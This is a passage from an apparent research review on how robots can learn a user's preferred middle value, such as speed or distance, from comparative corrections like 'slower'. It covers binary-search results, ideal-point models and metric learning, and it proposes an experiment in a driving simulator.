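| Changing lanes | 95%, 4.0 replies | 70%, 7.1 | 100%, 162.3 |
| Lifting with an arm | 100%, 2.8 | 70%, 12.2 | 60%, 159.5 |
| Moving like a snake | 85%, 4.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 5%, not reported |
| Walking | 100%, 3.8 | 95%, 5.5 | 100%, 84.6 |

A trial of the binary search succeeded if the result fell within a set tolerance of the target. The tolerance divided each property's range into roughly five to ten parts, and narrowing the range to one part takes between 2.3 and 3.3 halvings. The search needed about that many replies. With a tolerance five to ten times finer, the average rose to between 6.8 and 8 replies, and the success rate fell to between 55 and 80 percent.

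These are strong results for learning middle values, but the comparison with pairwise choices favors Guan and colleagues' method. Their networks had already learned step size and softness from about 200 labelled clips, whereas the pairwise learner had to work out what mattered from the choices alone. However, the labelling effort is shared across all later users.

Both of Guan and colleagues' methods did worse when the target was near either end of the range. In one failed search, raising the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 didn't produce a longer step, and the search got stuck. By contrast, a linear reward with a plain speed feature easily produces the fastest or slowest motion but needs a trade-off with another feature to produce a speed in between.

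The feedback was also simpler than speech, since each reply named a property and asked for more or less of it. In some versions, a written description replaced the property's number in the list, but nobody had to interpret a remark like "careful, that's a bit fast". As with cuts, one wrong "decrease" can make the target unreachable.

A more basic limitation is that the method learns targets but not how much each one matters. Its reward depends on the distance between the motion's scores and the targets, with every property weighted equally. If a robot can't match both the preferred step size and the preferred softness, the reward gives it no basis for choosing the one the user would rather give up. With v and v² as separate features, the ratio of their weights sets the target, and the size of those weights relative to the others sets how much missing the target matters.

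### Ideal points

Research on recommendations has a general version of this idea, the ideal-point model, which represents each item and a person's perfect item as points in a space of features. People like an item less the farther it is from their ideal point. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, note that too much of a feature can therefore be as bad as too little. They cite evidence that such models match people's behaviour better than a common alternative that treats preferences as monotone.

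Let x be the ideal point, and suppose a person prefers an item at y to one at z. Then x is closer to y, and comparing the squared distances gives

2(y − z) · x > ‖y‖² − ‖z‖²

This is again a half-space, but of possible ideal points instead of possible weights. Its boundary lies halfway between the two items. Someone who prefers speed 9 to speed 12 has an ideal below 10.5. The correction "slower" at speed 12 compares 12 with a speed only slightly below it, so the ideal is below 12.

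The ideal-point model is closely related to adding plain and squared features. If a motion has speed v and the ideal speed is x, the negative squared distance between them is 2xv − v² − x². The x² term is the same for every motion, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The other two terms are a linear reward with weight 2x on v and a fixed weight of −1 on v². Learning the ideal speed is therefore the same problem as learning the weight on v.

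Massimino and Davenport also show that, with randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons needed to locate the ideal point grows roughly in proportion to n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions and ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many comparisons. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces the number substantially. A robot that tries a new speed after every remark already chooses its comparisons this way, and for a single quantity, halving the error takes only one more correct remark.

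Ordinary distance treats the features as independent, which can mislead the learner. Suppose speed and distance to the table both run from 0 to 1, and a person's ideal is 0.5 for each. They don't mind a fast arm so much when it is far from the table. If their displeasure is

s² − 1.6·s·d + d²

where s and d are the differences from the ideal speed and distance, then an arm that an obstacle keeps at distance 0.9 should move at 0.82. At speed 0.6 the person will say "faster". A learner that ignores the interaction will conclude that their ideal speed is above 0.6, when it is 0.5.

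*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) addresses this by learning the ideal point together with a distance that allows such interactions. This takes more data, because the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of features, d. *One for All* (2022) shows that if many users share the same distance, the comparisons needed from each user fall from order d² to order d. A robot maker could therefore learn from all its customers how speed and distance interact, and ask each new customer only about their own ideal point.

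*PAL* (2024) applies the ideal-point view to language models, using a learned representation of the model's answers instead of fixed features. Like the recommendation work, it learns from choices between pairs. The same mathematics could handle a correction such as "slower" as easily as a pairwise choice, but someone would still have to show that people's corrections fit the ideal-point model.

### An untested case

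For a quantity that a machine already measures, such as speed, the best first repair is probably to include both the quantity and its square in the reward and compute each cut from the local slope. This keeps the reward linear in its weights and lets the machine learn both the target and its importance. Learned targets are more useful for properties like softness, which people can rank but engineers can't easily write down.

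No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these repairs with comparatives from people who prefer a middle value. None of the remarks in QuickLAP's simulations was about speed. The simulated users in the 2025 extension of Yang and colleagues' work had linear rewards. The simulated tests in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* were about avoiding objects and dangerous ground.

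*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses a different kind of correction that might help with preferred distances. A person rearranges the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the change. Someone could slide a laptop away from the arm's path and stop where the gap feels right, which would show a middle value without words. But this wouldn't work for speed, and it doesn't test what a machine should learn from "farther".

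Researchers could run the missing test in QuickLAP's driving simulator with few changes. They could assign each participant a preferred speed, sometimes above the car's target and sometimes below it, and start the car on either side of that preference. Participants would correct the car only with remarks such as "slower" and "a bit faster". The main measure should be the speed the car ends up driving, because an error in the weights means little when no weights on the list can produce the speed the person wants.
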